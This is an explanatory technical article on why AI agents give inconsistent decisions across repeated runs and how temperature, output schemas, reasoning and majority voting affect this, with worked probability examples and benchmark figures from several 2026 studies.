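# Reducing random inconsistency in AI agents' decisions: lower temperature, output schemas, chain of thought and majority voting

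## What agent inconsistency is and how it is measured

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by choosing actions one after another, such as looking up a record, reading the result and deciding what to do next. An agent given the same task and instructions twice may take different steps the second time and reach a different result, which engineers call inconsistency. This is often harmless or even welcome in a brainstorming tool, but in an agent that grants refunds or changes insurance claims, it means that two customers in the same position can get opposite answers.

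Engineers have four standard remedies for inconsistency. They can lower the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. They can restrict answers to an output schema, a fixed set of fields and permitted values. They can have the model write down its reasoning or its criteria before it decides. They can also run the model several times and take the majority answer. These remedies act on different kinds of variation.

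### How one token changes a run

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called *sampling*, and appends it to the text. Each drawn token becomes part of the input for all the tokens after it.

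An agent puts this process inside a loop. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) describes a typical set-up. The model receives general instructions and the user's task. It replies with a tool call, a structured request such as "look up this contact" or "send this email". The software executes the call and adds the result to the text the model reads. The model then makes another call or writes its final answer. A *run* is one complete execution, from input to final result. A different token can therefore alter a run both by shifting the probabilities of later tokens and by changing a tool call, so that different information comes back.

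A very small difference between two runs can lead to different outcomes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and looked for the first token at which two runs of the same task differed. In one pair, an agent built on the model Qwen3-32B had to change a component of Django, a web framework. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched inside a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

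Most differences in wording have no such effect. The ones that count lie at *decision points*, places in a run where the agent picks one of several actions or verdicts that lead to different outcomes. Take an agent that handles refund requests. For one particular request, it approves with probability 0.55, denies with probability 0.35 and escalates to a person with probability 0.10. (Each figure adds up all the texts the model might write on the way to that verdict.) Two runs agree if both approve, both deny or both escalate:

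0.55² + 0.35² + 0.10² = 0.3025 + 0.1225 + 0.01 = 0.435

So two runs on the same request agree only 43.5% of the time, even though one verdict is clearly the most common. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) defines consistency more generally as the expected similarity between two outputs for the same input. If similarity is 1 for identical verdicts and 0 for all others, the expected similarity equals this sum.

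A run usually contains many decision points, and small chances of disagreement compound. If two runs have agreed so far, suppose the probability that they agree at the next point is 0.98. The probability that they agree at all 20 points is then 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. About a third of pairs therefore diverge at some point, even though each point looks reliable on its own.

This arithmetic is only a guide, because a real agent's risk is not spread evenly over the steps. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long chains of requests to software services, provides a check on the equivalent calculation for success. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks. If subtasks failed independently, it would pass about 35% of 20-subtask chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap probably comes from the grading, which does not recheck every intermediate result. The rest plausibly comes from correlation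 between subtasks, since a model that succeeds early in a chain tends to succeed later too.

The three sources of variation between runs are sampling, the serving system and the environment. The serving system is the hardware and software that run the model. Its arithmetic can differ slightly from one request to the next, which is how the two Django runs could diverge even at temperature zero. The environment varies when, for example, a search engine returns new results, a service times out or a customer phrases a reply differently. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) add in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* that a test can introduce its own variation through retry rules, time limits and loose scoring.

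Some apparent inconsistency comes from runs that fail before reaching a decision. *ARIA* (2026) evaluates an agent that tests infotainment systems, using six scenarios run five times each. For each scenario, all the runs that reached a verdict agreed. Most of the variation came from runs that gave no verdict because they hit a step limit or ran out of retries.

### Random variation and systematic error

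Suppose the company's policy is to approve the refund in the example. The agent is then wrong on 45% of runs, but its most frequent verdict, which repeated runs would reveal, is right. If the policy is instead to deny the refund, the probabilities are the same and two runs still agree 43.5% of the time, but the agent is wrong on 65% of runs and its most frequent verdict is wrong. Making the agent always return its most probable verdict would give perfect consistency in both cases, but accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, would be 100% in the first case and zero in the second.

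The second case is a *systematic error*, which the model makes on most samples of the input, so repetition does not remove it. Consistency concerns only whether runs agree with one another. Consistency and accuracy can be close, as in *ARIA*, where 25 of the 30 runs matched the most common result for their scenario and 24 matched the truth, but they can also differ widely.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) provides the best data for separating the two kinds of failure. The researchers built 507 business tasks, including refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, and gave each model 20 attempts at every task. A program checked the final state of the company's records, so an attempt failed if the agent changed the wrong record or made an extra change.

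| Model | Attempts passed | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same accuracy, but Kimi-K3 is much less consistent. It can do nearly every task but fails most of them some of the time. GPT-6 Astra got the same result on all 20 attempts at about three-quarters of the tasks, including 147 that it failed every time. Removing random variation could therefore change far more of Kimi-K3's results than GPT-6 Astra's.

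The same split shows up by type of decision. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, including one class of routing decision where the agent should divert. Of 13 agents, 11 got no task in that class right on all three attempts, and the failures recurred when agents repeated the same tasks.

A model can fail a task on every run because the task is flawed. *APIFlow-Bench* reports 18 chains, out of 226, that none of 19 models ever passed. In each of them, the grader checked intermediate steps that the instructions did not mention.

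### Measures of consistency

The simplest measure, the *agreement score*, uses only the agent's answers. It is the share of runs that give the most frequent answer. If the refund agent approves six times in ten, denies three times and escalates once, its agreement score is 0.6. The 43.5% above is a different measure, which compares runs in pairs. The agreement score is imprecise when there are few runs. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, derives that, with 95% confidence, a score from ten runs lies within 0.43 of its true value, and a score from 20 runs within 0.30. These margins are too wide for the score to be much help on a single task, but averages over hundreds of tasks vary much less.

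Where a correct outcome exists, researchers more often count successes. *pass@1* is the probability that one attempt succeeds. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* the probability that all k succeed. For a task on which the agent succeeds with probability p, the formulas are:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- pass^k = pᵏ

A benchmark's score is an average over its tasks, so two agents with the same score can differ in consistency. Suppose both have a pass@1 of 60%. If one always solves the same 60% of tasks, its pass@5 (at least one success in five attempts) and its pass^5 (success in all five) are both 60%. If the other has a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt, its pass@5 is 99% and its pass^5 is 8%.

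The exact value of p is unknown, so researchers estimate it from the c successes in m runs, and the result depends slightly on the estimator. Bjarnason and colleagues use the share of all possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded. Li and colleagues use (c/m)ᵏ, so a task passed on 19 of 20 attempts adds 0.36 to the pass^20 total, where the first method would add 0. Kimi-K3 therefore has a pass^20 of 17.6% by their estimate, although it passed only 13.4% of the tasks on all 20 attempts.

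The gap between pass@k and pass^k is often much larger than the accuracy differences reported on leaderboards. Across the 19 models in *APIFlow-Bench*, with five runs per task, pass@5 ranged only from 85.4% to 92.3%, while pass^5 ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. A coding assistant can retry until the tests pass, but a refund agent usually cannot, because the money has already moved. A refund agent's failures are also hard to spot. In tests by Li and colleagues, 81% of failed attempts had changed a record and then ended normally.

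Averages can also hide the variation. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 tasks passed at least once in five runs, but only 12 passed every time. The average score still barely changed between the original runs and the repeats, because gains on some tasks canceled losses on others.

Mustahsan and colleagues deal with this by splitting the variance of the results into variance between tasks and variance within them. Their *intraclass correlation* is the between-task variance divided by the total. It is near 1 when the task determines the result and near 0 when chance does. On the hardest level of GAIA, a test of general assistants that need web browsing and other tools, GPT-4o with search scored 0.304 and GPT-5 with search 0.629. The correlation also falls when all the tasks are about equally hard, even if the agent is just as consistent, so it suits comparisons between agents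 on one benchmark better than comparisons between benchmarks.

Other measures look at the path a run takes. The number of *distinct action sequences* counts how many different series of actions occur in a set of runs. It is easy to grasp but crude, since one extra lookup makes a new sequence. *Tool-sequence similarity*, in Yagubyan's definition, is more forgiving. For two runs it is

1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer sequence),

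where the edit distance is the number of tool names one must insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other. If one run looks up the order, checks the policy and issues the refund, and another skips the policy check, the edit distance is 1 and the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. *Argument consistency* compares what the agent put into the calls. At each step it divides the number of field-and-value pairs that two runs share by the number of different pairs in both together. For both measures Yagubyan averages over all pairs of runs.

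### Where runs diverge, and whether it matters

Mehta tested four models on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. The agent had tools to search for titles, retrieve a text and finish with an answer. Each model ran each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs. Over ten runs of the same question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 2.3 distinct action sequences on average, GPT-5 2.4, Gemini 3 Pro 3.2 and Llama 3.1 70B 4.2.

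Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on 50.5% of questions, compared with 4–6% for Claude and GPT-5 and 18.8% across all four models. Llama was less accurate on these questions, answering 71.7% correctly, compared with 85.8% of those on which its runs diverged later. In Mehta's interpretation, the first search query largely determines the path a run takes.

Models were less accurate on questions where their runs varied more. Accuracy was 82–87%, depending on the model, when the ten runs on a question followed at most two sequences, and 41–65% when they followed four or more. Part of the reason is that hard questions cause both varied runs and mistakes. When Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link became much weaker for GPT-5 and Llama, mostly persisted for Gemini and disappeared for Claude, which had few mistakes to explain. On 5.5–10% of questions, the runs followed only one or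 two sequences but the majority answer was wrong. Measuring disagreement between runs does not reveal these systematic errors.

Inconsistency also distorts comparisons between models. Mehta drew one run per question at random, ranked the four models by accuracy, and repeated this 10,000 times. In 29.3% of the draws, the ranking differed from the one based on all runs. This figure depends on how close the models' accuracies are. Here Claude led GPT-5 by only 1.9 points and Llama led Gemini by 1.5, but leaderboard gaps are often that small. Bjarnason and colleagues found that a coding agent's single-pass score on 500 tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points over ten passes. They calculated that detecting a true improvement of two points takes about nine passes per agent.

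While HotpotQA involves only reading, Yagubyan tested agents on 19 office tasks that require action, such as finding a contact and emailing them, or checking a calendar and booking a free slot. Six models did each task ten times at a temperature of 1.0, which gave 1,140 records of tool calls. The ten tools were simulated and always returned the same output for the same input, so the environment added no variation. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order (average tool-sequence similarity was 0.87), but the arguments they passed varied more (average argument consistency was 0.69). Their closing messages to the user were word-for-word identical less than 5% of the time. As in Mehta's study, runs diverged early, with 60% of first differences falling within the first two steps.

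Only similarity in the tool sequence predicted success. In model-and-task combinations with a similarity of at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% in the rest. Argument consistency had no significant relation to correctness (correlation of 0.12). Yagubyan concludes that differences in arguments, such as a differently formatted date or a reworded search query, are benign.

That conclusion needs two qualifications. The scoring counted a run as wrong if it left out a required tool, so skipping a step lowered both similarity and correctness, and the scoring itself created part of the link between them. More important for decisions, a verdict can be a tool argument, which a comparison of tool sequences misses. If the refund agent records its decision through a single tool with a field for "approve", "deny" or "escalate", an approval and a denial have identical tool sequences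 and a similarity of 1.0, even though the customers get opposite answers. An engineer who monitors such an agent has to compare that field separately, since an average over all arguments would obscure a changed decision among harmless differences in phrasing.

### Reliability in newer models

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat consistency as one part of a wider property, as engineers do in aviation and nuclear power. They propose twelve measures:

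- **Consistency** (four measures): whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same.
- **Robustness** (three): whether accuracy survives tool failures, changes in data formats and rewordings of the request.
- **Predictability** (three): whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher on the tasks that succeed, and a combined score for both.
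- **Safety** (two): how often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm follows when it does.

Their measure of outcome consistency for a task with success rate p is (2p − 1)². It equals 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. If approval is correct, the refund agent's success rate is 0.55 and its score is (2 × 0.55 − 1)² = 0.01, close to the minimum.

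They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on GAIA and on a cleaned set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. Each model did every task five times, at temperature zero where its provider allowed the setting. Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, but outcome consistency stayed low for all the models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a task. The agents varied less in the kinds of action they took than in the order of those actions. Yagubyan's tasks averaged only two or three calls, so there were fewer possible orders.

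Rabanser and colleagues argue that consistency needs its own measure because, although a perfectly accurate agent would always be consistent, no current agent is near perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. Among imperfect agents, one that fails on a known set of tasks is far easier to manage than one that fails anywhere, since a company can send those tasks to a person. The other measures can stay informative even when accuracy is high. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five agents built on GPT-5 and its successors passed 93% of their runs on average but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%.

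In the counts by Li and colleagues, the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far more consistent on the 507 tasks than earlier ones. GPT-5.4 had mixed results on 334 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 129, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had mixed results on 347 and Claude Opus 5 on 160. Much of GPT-6 Astra's gain in consistency came from failing more tasks on every run. It never passed 147 tasks, compared with 45 for GPT-5.4, and its accuracy was seven points lower.

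## Lower temperature: what it changes and what it costs

The most direct way to reduce random variation is to lower the temperature, which makes each draw of a token less random. Temperature is a number, T, that the software applies to the model's scores just before the draw. Lowering it takes no extra computation and no change to the agent's instructions. It makes an agent much more consistent where the model already scores one option clearly above the others, but does little where the scores are close. Customers can no longer change the temperature on many of the newest models.

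### How temperature changes the probabilities

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called the *softmax*. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability at temperature T is

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where exp is the exponential function and the sum covers all the tokens. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. At T = 1, the formula gives the model's unmodified probabilities, pᵢ. Dividing a score by T before taking the exponential has the same effect as raising the exponential to the power 1/T, so an equivalent formula is

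pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, and 0.2 raises them to the fifth power. Both shrink small probabilities proportionally more than large ones, so the most likely option's probability rises after rescaling. Temperatures above 1 have the opposite effect.

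Suppose the refund agent writes its verdict as a single token, with the earlier probabilities of 0.55 for approve, 0.35 for deny and 0.10 for escalate. Squaring these for T = 0.5 gives 0.3025, 0.1225 and 0.01, which add up to 0.435. Dividing each square by 0.435 gives the new probabilities, 0.695, 0.282 and 0.023. The table shows the same calculation for other temperatures.

| Temperature | Approve | Deny | Escalate | Chance that two runs agree |
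|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.0002 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The formula is undefined at T = 0, so at that setting the software picks the most probable token every time, a method called *greedy decoding*. The agreement of 1 in the last row is theoretical, because the serving system can still make runs differ.

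A low temperature helps less when the leading options have similar probabilities. In the example, approve is 1.57 times as probable as deny, and at T = 0.2 the ratio becomes (0.55 ÷ 0.35)⁵, or about 9.6. On a harder request, the three verdicts might have probabilities of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The first is only 1.06 times as probable as the second, and the fifth power of that ratio is just 1.33. At T = 0.2, the first verdict has a probability of only 0.46, and the chance that two runs agree rises from 0.34 to 0.37. The temperature would have to fall to about 0.026 for the first verdict to reach a probability of 0.9.

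A lower temperature thus removes most of the variation at decision points where one option is much more likely than the others, but leaves most of it where the options are about equally likely. In the earlier example, a run has 20 decision points, and two runs agree at each with probability 0.98. If each point is a choice between two tokens, a temperature of 0.5 raises the agreement at each point to 0.9998 and the agreement over the whole run from 0.67 to 0.996. But if the run also contains one three-way choice as close as the harder refund request, the agreement over the whole run is only about 0.34. The customers who still get inconsistent answers will mostly be those with borderline cases.

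Lowering the temperature also suppresses less likely options that may be useful. The refund agent escalates one in ten requests like this one at T = 1, but fewer than one in 5,000 at T = 0.2. If those escalations reflected real doubt about the request, the staff who handle escalated cases would almost never learn of it at the lower temperature.

Two related settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. *Top-k* keeps only the k most probable tokens. *Top-p* keeps tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities add up to at least p. In an example from Google, three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a top-p of 0.5 keeps only the first two. For the original refund request, a top-k of 2 or a top-p of 0.8 would remove escalation and leave approve at 0.61 and deny at 0.39, so two runs would agree 52% of the time. These settings prevent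 rare, odd choices, but runs can still disagree between the likely ones unless the settings are so strict that only one token is left.

### Why greedy decoding can give a minority answer

The calculation above applies when the verdict is the next token. Most agents write some text first, and then the probability of a verdict is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that lead to it. Temperature acts on each token separately, not on that sum. Greedy decoding can therefore return a verdict that most samples would not.

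Suppose the refund agent begins its answer with the date of purchase (probability 0.40), the condition of the item (0.35) or the customer's history (0.25). If it starts with the date, it always denies the refund; otherwise it always approves. At T = 1, it approves the refund in 60% of samples. Under greedy decoding, it always starts with the date, because that is the most probable opening, and so it denies the refund every time.

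Intermediate temperatures give intermediate results:

| Temperature | Runs that approve | Runs that deny | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 54% | 46% | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 38% | 62% | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 1 |

Lowering the temperature from T = 1 to T = 0.2 changes the most frequent verdict from approve to deny but barely changes the agreement between runs. An engineer who tracked only agreement would miss the reversal. If approval is the correct verdict, accuracy on this request falls from 60% to 38%, and to zero with greedy decoding. A majority vote over samples drawn at T = 1 would usually return approve.

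The most probable opening may instead lead to the right verdict, and the less probable ones to the wrong one. The arithmetic therefore gives no reason to expect greedy decoding to be generally more or less accurate than sampling. It does imply that results on individual requests become more extreme, with the agent nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

### What happened when researchers lowered the temperature

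Mehta ran a small test of this on agents in the HotpotQA study described earlier. The test used 20 of the 200 questions, with five runs per question for each of four models at temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 0.7.

| Model | Accuracy at T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | Distinct action sequences at T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 87% | 85% | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
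| GPT-5 | 85% | 87% | 87% | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 76% | 75% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | 83% | 82% | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.3 |

All four models followed fewer distinct sequences at temperature zero than at 0.7. At temperature zero, Claude and Gemini followed only one sequence per question, but Llama averaged 2.3 over five runs and was slightly more consistent at 0.3. Accuracy stayed within two points for every model.

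Flat accuracy with rising consistency fits the refund example. If the agent has those probabilities on two requests, and approval is right for the first and denial for the second, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 raises average accuracy only from 45% to 50%. But accuracy is then 91% on the first request and 9% on the second, so a company that lowers the temperature should compare results task by task.

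The test is too small to rule out a modest effect on accuracy. Each percentage comes from 100 runs, and the five runs on a question tend to succeed or fail together. If one question went from always right to always wrong, accuracy would drop by five points. The test also measured consistency by the paths agents took, not by their answers.

Mehta got a different result with an older model, GPT-4o. On a separate set of 100 questions, its accuracy rose nine points at temperature zero, the largest effect of temperature in the study. A low temperature can therefore help a model even if it doesn't help its successors, so engineers have to measure the effect on the model they use.

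A moderately low temperature seems to achieve less on longer tasks. Mehta also ran the four models at a temperature of 0.5 on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix problems in real software. The standard deviation of the number of steps was 17.7% of the mean for Claude, the most consistent model, and 68.9% for Llama, the least consistent. On HotpotQA, at the higher temperature of 0.7, the figures were 8.2% and 22.1%. The two benchmarks differ in much more than temperature, so this comparison does not isolate its effect, but it shows that agents on long tasks can vary widely at a setting below the usual default of 1.

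Temperature settings do not always take effect. In Mehta's first attempt with Gemini 3 Pro at a temperature of 0.7, more than 99% of runs had identical action sequences. The service that relayed the requests did not fully apply the temperature unless top-p was also set below 1. With top-p at 0.95, the main experiment averaged 3.2 distinct sequences per question. Had this gone unnoticed, the study would have reported Gemini as almost perfectly consistent. GPT-5's small change, from 1.6 sequences to 1.4, may have a similar explanation, because OpenAI restricts the temperature setting on its reasoning models.

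Less variation also means fewer chances to find a right answer. On the hardest questions in the main HotpotQA experiment, the ten runs followed at least four different sequences for 69 combinations of model and question, and at least one run was correct in 27 of those combinations. These occasional successes help only an agent that can check its result and retry. Majority voting also needs some variation, because identical samples add no information.

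### Repetition and looping

Very low temperatures can also make a model repeat itself. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*, published in November 2025, strongly recommended leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0 and warned that lower values might cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematical or reasoning tasks. Google said that tuning the temperature often helped earlier models, but that Gemini 3's reasoning is optimized for the default. It advised developers to remove any low temperatures they had set to make outputs deterministic.

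Under the formula, lowering the temperature can keep an agent in a loop for much longer. Suppose an agent's search has returned nothing useful, and its next token decides whether it repeats the same search (probability 0.9) or tries something else (0.1), with these probabilities unchanged after each repetition. At T = 1, the agent needs ten draws on average before it tries something else. At T = 0.5, the odds of repeating rise from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1, and it needs 82 draws. At T = 0.2 it needs about 59,000, and under greedy decoding it never leaves the loop. A real agent would reach its step limit long before that and end without a verdict, as some runs did in the tests of infotainment systems described earlier.

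Reasoning models are more exposed to this because they may write thousands of tokens before they answer, and a loop anywhere in that text can use up the token budget. Each repeated passage in the input also tends to make another repetition more likely.

How often this happens is less clear. Google's guide offers no measurements. Mehta's test included Gemini 3 Pro, the model the guide introduced, and the model's accuracy was 75% at both temperature zero and 0.7. But those runs were short, averaging about five steps in the main experiment, and the questions were lookups, which the warning does not emphasize. The warning and Mehta's result are compatible if low temperatures cause problems mainly in long chains of reasoning. Anyone who sets a low temperature for a reasoning model should count the runs that reach a limit without answering, as well as the wrong answers.

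### The control is disappearing

The main AI companies are now withdrawing the temperature setting from their *APIs*, the interfaces through which customers' software usually sends requests to a model. OpenAI began restricting it in 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model.

In July 2026, Google went further and deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k for Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and all later Gemini models. The two named models ignore the settings, and future generations will return an error for requests that include them. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a later model, still ignores them, according to Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash*.

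Some recent Anthropic models reject requests to lower the temperature. The *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record that Claude Opus 4.7, launched in April, and Opus 4.8, launched in May, return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. Claude Haiku 5.5, a model for high-volume work launched in October, can also return one. For Claude Fable 5.2, launched in November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out all three settings. For the previous version, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* says that a request can set temperature only to 1.0 and top-p only to 0.99, or omit either, and that it cannot include top-k.

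Moving an agent that relied on a low temperature to one of these models can bring back the variation that the setting had removed. An error at least alerts the engineer, but whether a request returns one can depend on the route it takes to the model. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, accepts a temperature for Claude Opus 4.7 but ignores it without returning an error, so an engineer reading the code could think the setting still works.

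An engineer can test for this by choosing a request on which the agent's verdicts are known to vary and sending it ten times. For the refund request with probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, ten identical verdicts would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time at T = 1. If the verdicts vary about as much as they did before the temperature was lowered, the setting is probably having no effect. A request for which one verdict is much more likely than the others is no use here, because the model's answers will be consistent at any temperature.

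### What the companies recommend instead

Both companies direct developers toward instructions. Google recommends putting explicit rules for the specific use in a system instruction, the general text a model receives before the task. AI Beat (2026) reports Anthropic's reasoning that the sampling settings were a poor way to control a model's output and that prompting was more reliable. Anthropic also pointed out that a temperature of zero had never guaranteed identical outputs, according to *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026).

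Instructions, unlike temperature, change the model's underlying probabilities. Suppose the company tells its refund agent to approve any return within 30 days. For a request that meets the condition, the rule might raise the probability of approval to 0.95, with 0.04 for denial and 0.01 for escalation. Two runs would then agree 90% of the time at T = 1, compared with 83% at T = 0.2 without the rule. A rule can also correct a systematic error by making a different verdict the most probable one, whereas a lower temperature would only entrench the error. But someone has to write the rule, and the model's original uncertainty remains for any request that no rule covers.

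Google advises developers using Gemini 3.7 Flash to control determinism through an output schema and the thinking level, which can be low, medium or high. Anthropic offers a similar effort setting, which controls how deeply the model thinks. Even with a schema, two permitted verdicts can be equally probable.

The thinking level's effect on consistency is less clear. More thinking may lead the model to the same conclusion more often, especially if the task has a definite answer. But it also adds random draws before the decision, so two runs have more places to diverge. Google's guide gives no figures for either effect. Developers who use these settings should test how often runs agree at each level on their own tasks.

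Developers should also set the effort level explicitly, because the default varies between models. Anthropic notes that Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and Claude Fable 5.2 to high. A request that omits the setting will still succeed after a switch between the two, but its cost, speed and results may change. Even at a fixed level, Fable 5.2 controls when and how much it thinks, and developers cannot turn thinking off. The amount of reasoning behind a decision can therefore differ between runs.

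### Who can still set the temperature

Some older hosted models still accept a temperature setting. The code samples in Google's *Content generation parameters* set a temperature of zero for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In November 2026, Anthropic wrote that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 might lack the company's watermark if the request used a non-default temperature, which implies that the model still accepts non-default values. Fewer models will accept the setting as companies retire old ones. Anthropic was due to remove Claude Sonnet 4.5, which followed a single path on every question at temperature zero in Mehta's test, from its API on November 30, 2026.

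The lasting exception is *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. Anyone who runs such a model also runs the software that draws the tokens, so they can set any temperature. Llama 3.1 70B is the only open-weight model in Mehta's test. Lowering its temperature from 0.7 to zero reduced its distinct sequences by about 30% and left its accuracy unchanged, but it still varied the most of the models tested.

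An engineer who controls the software can also use different temperatures within one answer. The model writes its reasoning at the default temperature, which lowers the risk of loops, and then chooses its verdict by greedy decoding. This removes the randomness of the final draw, but two runs whose reasoning reaches different conclusions will still return different verdicts.

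## Why temperature zero still gives different answers

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so two identical requests should produce identical text, but on a shared server they often don't. The server's arithmetic changes slightly with the number of requests it is processing, and occasionally that is enough to make a different token the most probable. This changes the wording of many answers but the conclusion of far fewer. Engineers who run their own servers can remove the effect if they accept slower responses.

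### How other customers' traffic changes a token

Computers store a language model's numbers in a *floating-point* format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. This rounding can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,000 + 4 = 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Many models run in a 16-bit format with between two and three decimal digits of precision, although the hardware usually keeps more digits while adding.

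Each score that a model computes depends on a very large number of additions. A GPU, the kind of chip that runs most language models, divides this work among many cores, using low-level routines called *kernels*. The kernels that models use to write text normally combine the cores' results in a fixed order, even if the cores finish in an unpredictable one. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) shows that the unpredictable finishing order, a common explanation for the variation, is mostly not the cause. A GPU that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time.

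That order depends on the *batch*, the group of requests that a server processes together to make full use of the GPU. In a large batch, each core has enough work to handle a whole sum. In a small batch, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and then add their partial results. A sum of 1,000 items might run as a single series on a busy server and as four groups of 250 on a quiet one. Each method is repeatable, but the two can round differently. Batch size depends on how many other customers are sending requests at that moment, which no customer can see or control.

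Stored calculations are another source of variation, according to *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026). A server groups its additions differently when it reads 150 tokens at once than when it reads 100 and writes the other 50. An agent's history mixes text it has read with text it has written, so the next step can round differently if the server reuses its earlier calculations than if it reads the whole history again.

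Rounding error usually doesn't change the output, because greedy decoding uses only the ranking of the scores. A shift of 0.02 changes nothing if "approve" scores 20 and "deny" 18, but it can reverse their order if they score 20.00 and 19.99. Once the model chooses a different token, it is continuing a different text, so the later differences can be much larger than the original rounding error.

### The Thinking Machines experiment

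Thinking Machines Lab gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with Feynman's date of birth. At token 103, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

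Both continuations are true, since Queens is part of New York City. The split accounts for little of the variety. The 992 texts that continued with Queens must have diverged later, because no text appeared more than 78 times.

The engineers then switched to *batch-invariant* kernels, which add up a request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical. This is strong evidence that batching caused the variation, at least for this model and server.

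### How much the answers vary

Xin and colleagues tested how often such changes in wording alter the final answer. Using greedy decoding, they sent the 1,319 school mathematics problems in GSM8K to the same server eight at a time, 64 at a time and all at once. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text differed between these three conditions on 790 problems, but the final answer differed on only 33, or 2.5%. With Llama 3.1 70B, the text differed on 484 problems and the answer on 16.

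Accuracy hardly changed, staying between 93.7% and 94.0% for the Qwen model, because when the load changed, the model began getting about as many problems right as it began getting wrong. The problems are short and have definite answers, and the models solve most of them easily, so agents on longer tasks may vary more.

Other tests found more variation. According to the essay *How Repeated Runs Expose Instability Hidden by a Single Demo*, Atil and colleagues (2025) ran five models ten times on each of eight tasks, with settings that should have been deterministic. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. It differed by up to 70% depending on whether they counted the best or the worst of the ten results for each question. Yuan and colleagues (2025), also cited in the essay, changed only the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU generation. In one configuration, accuracy differed by up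 to 9% and response length by about 9,000 tokens. These are the largest gaps the researchers found, so a typical task will vary less.

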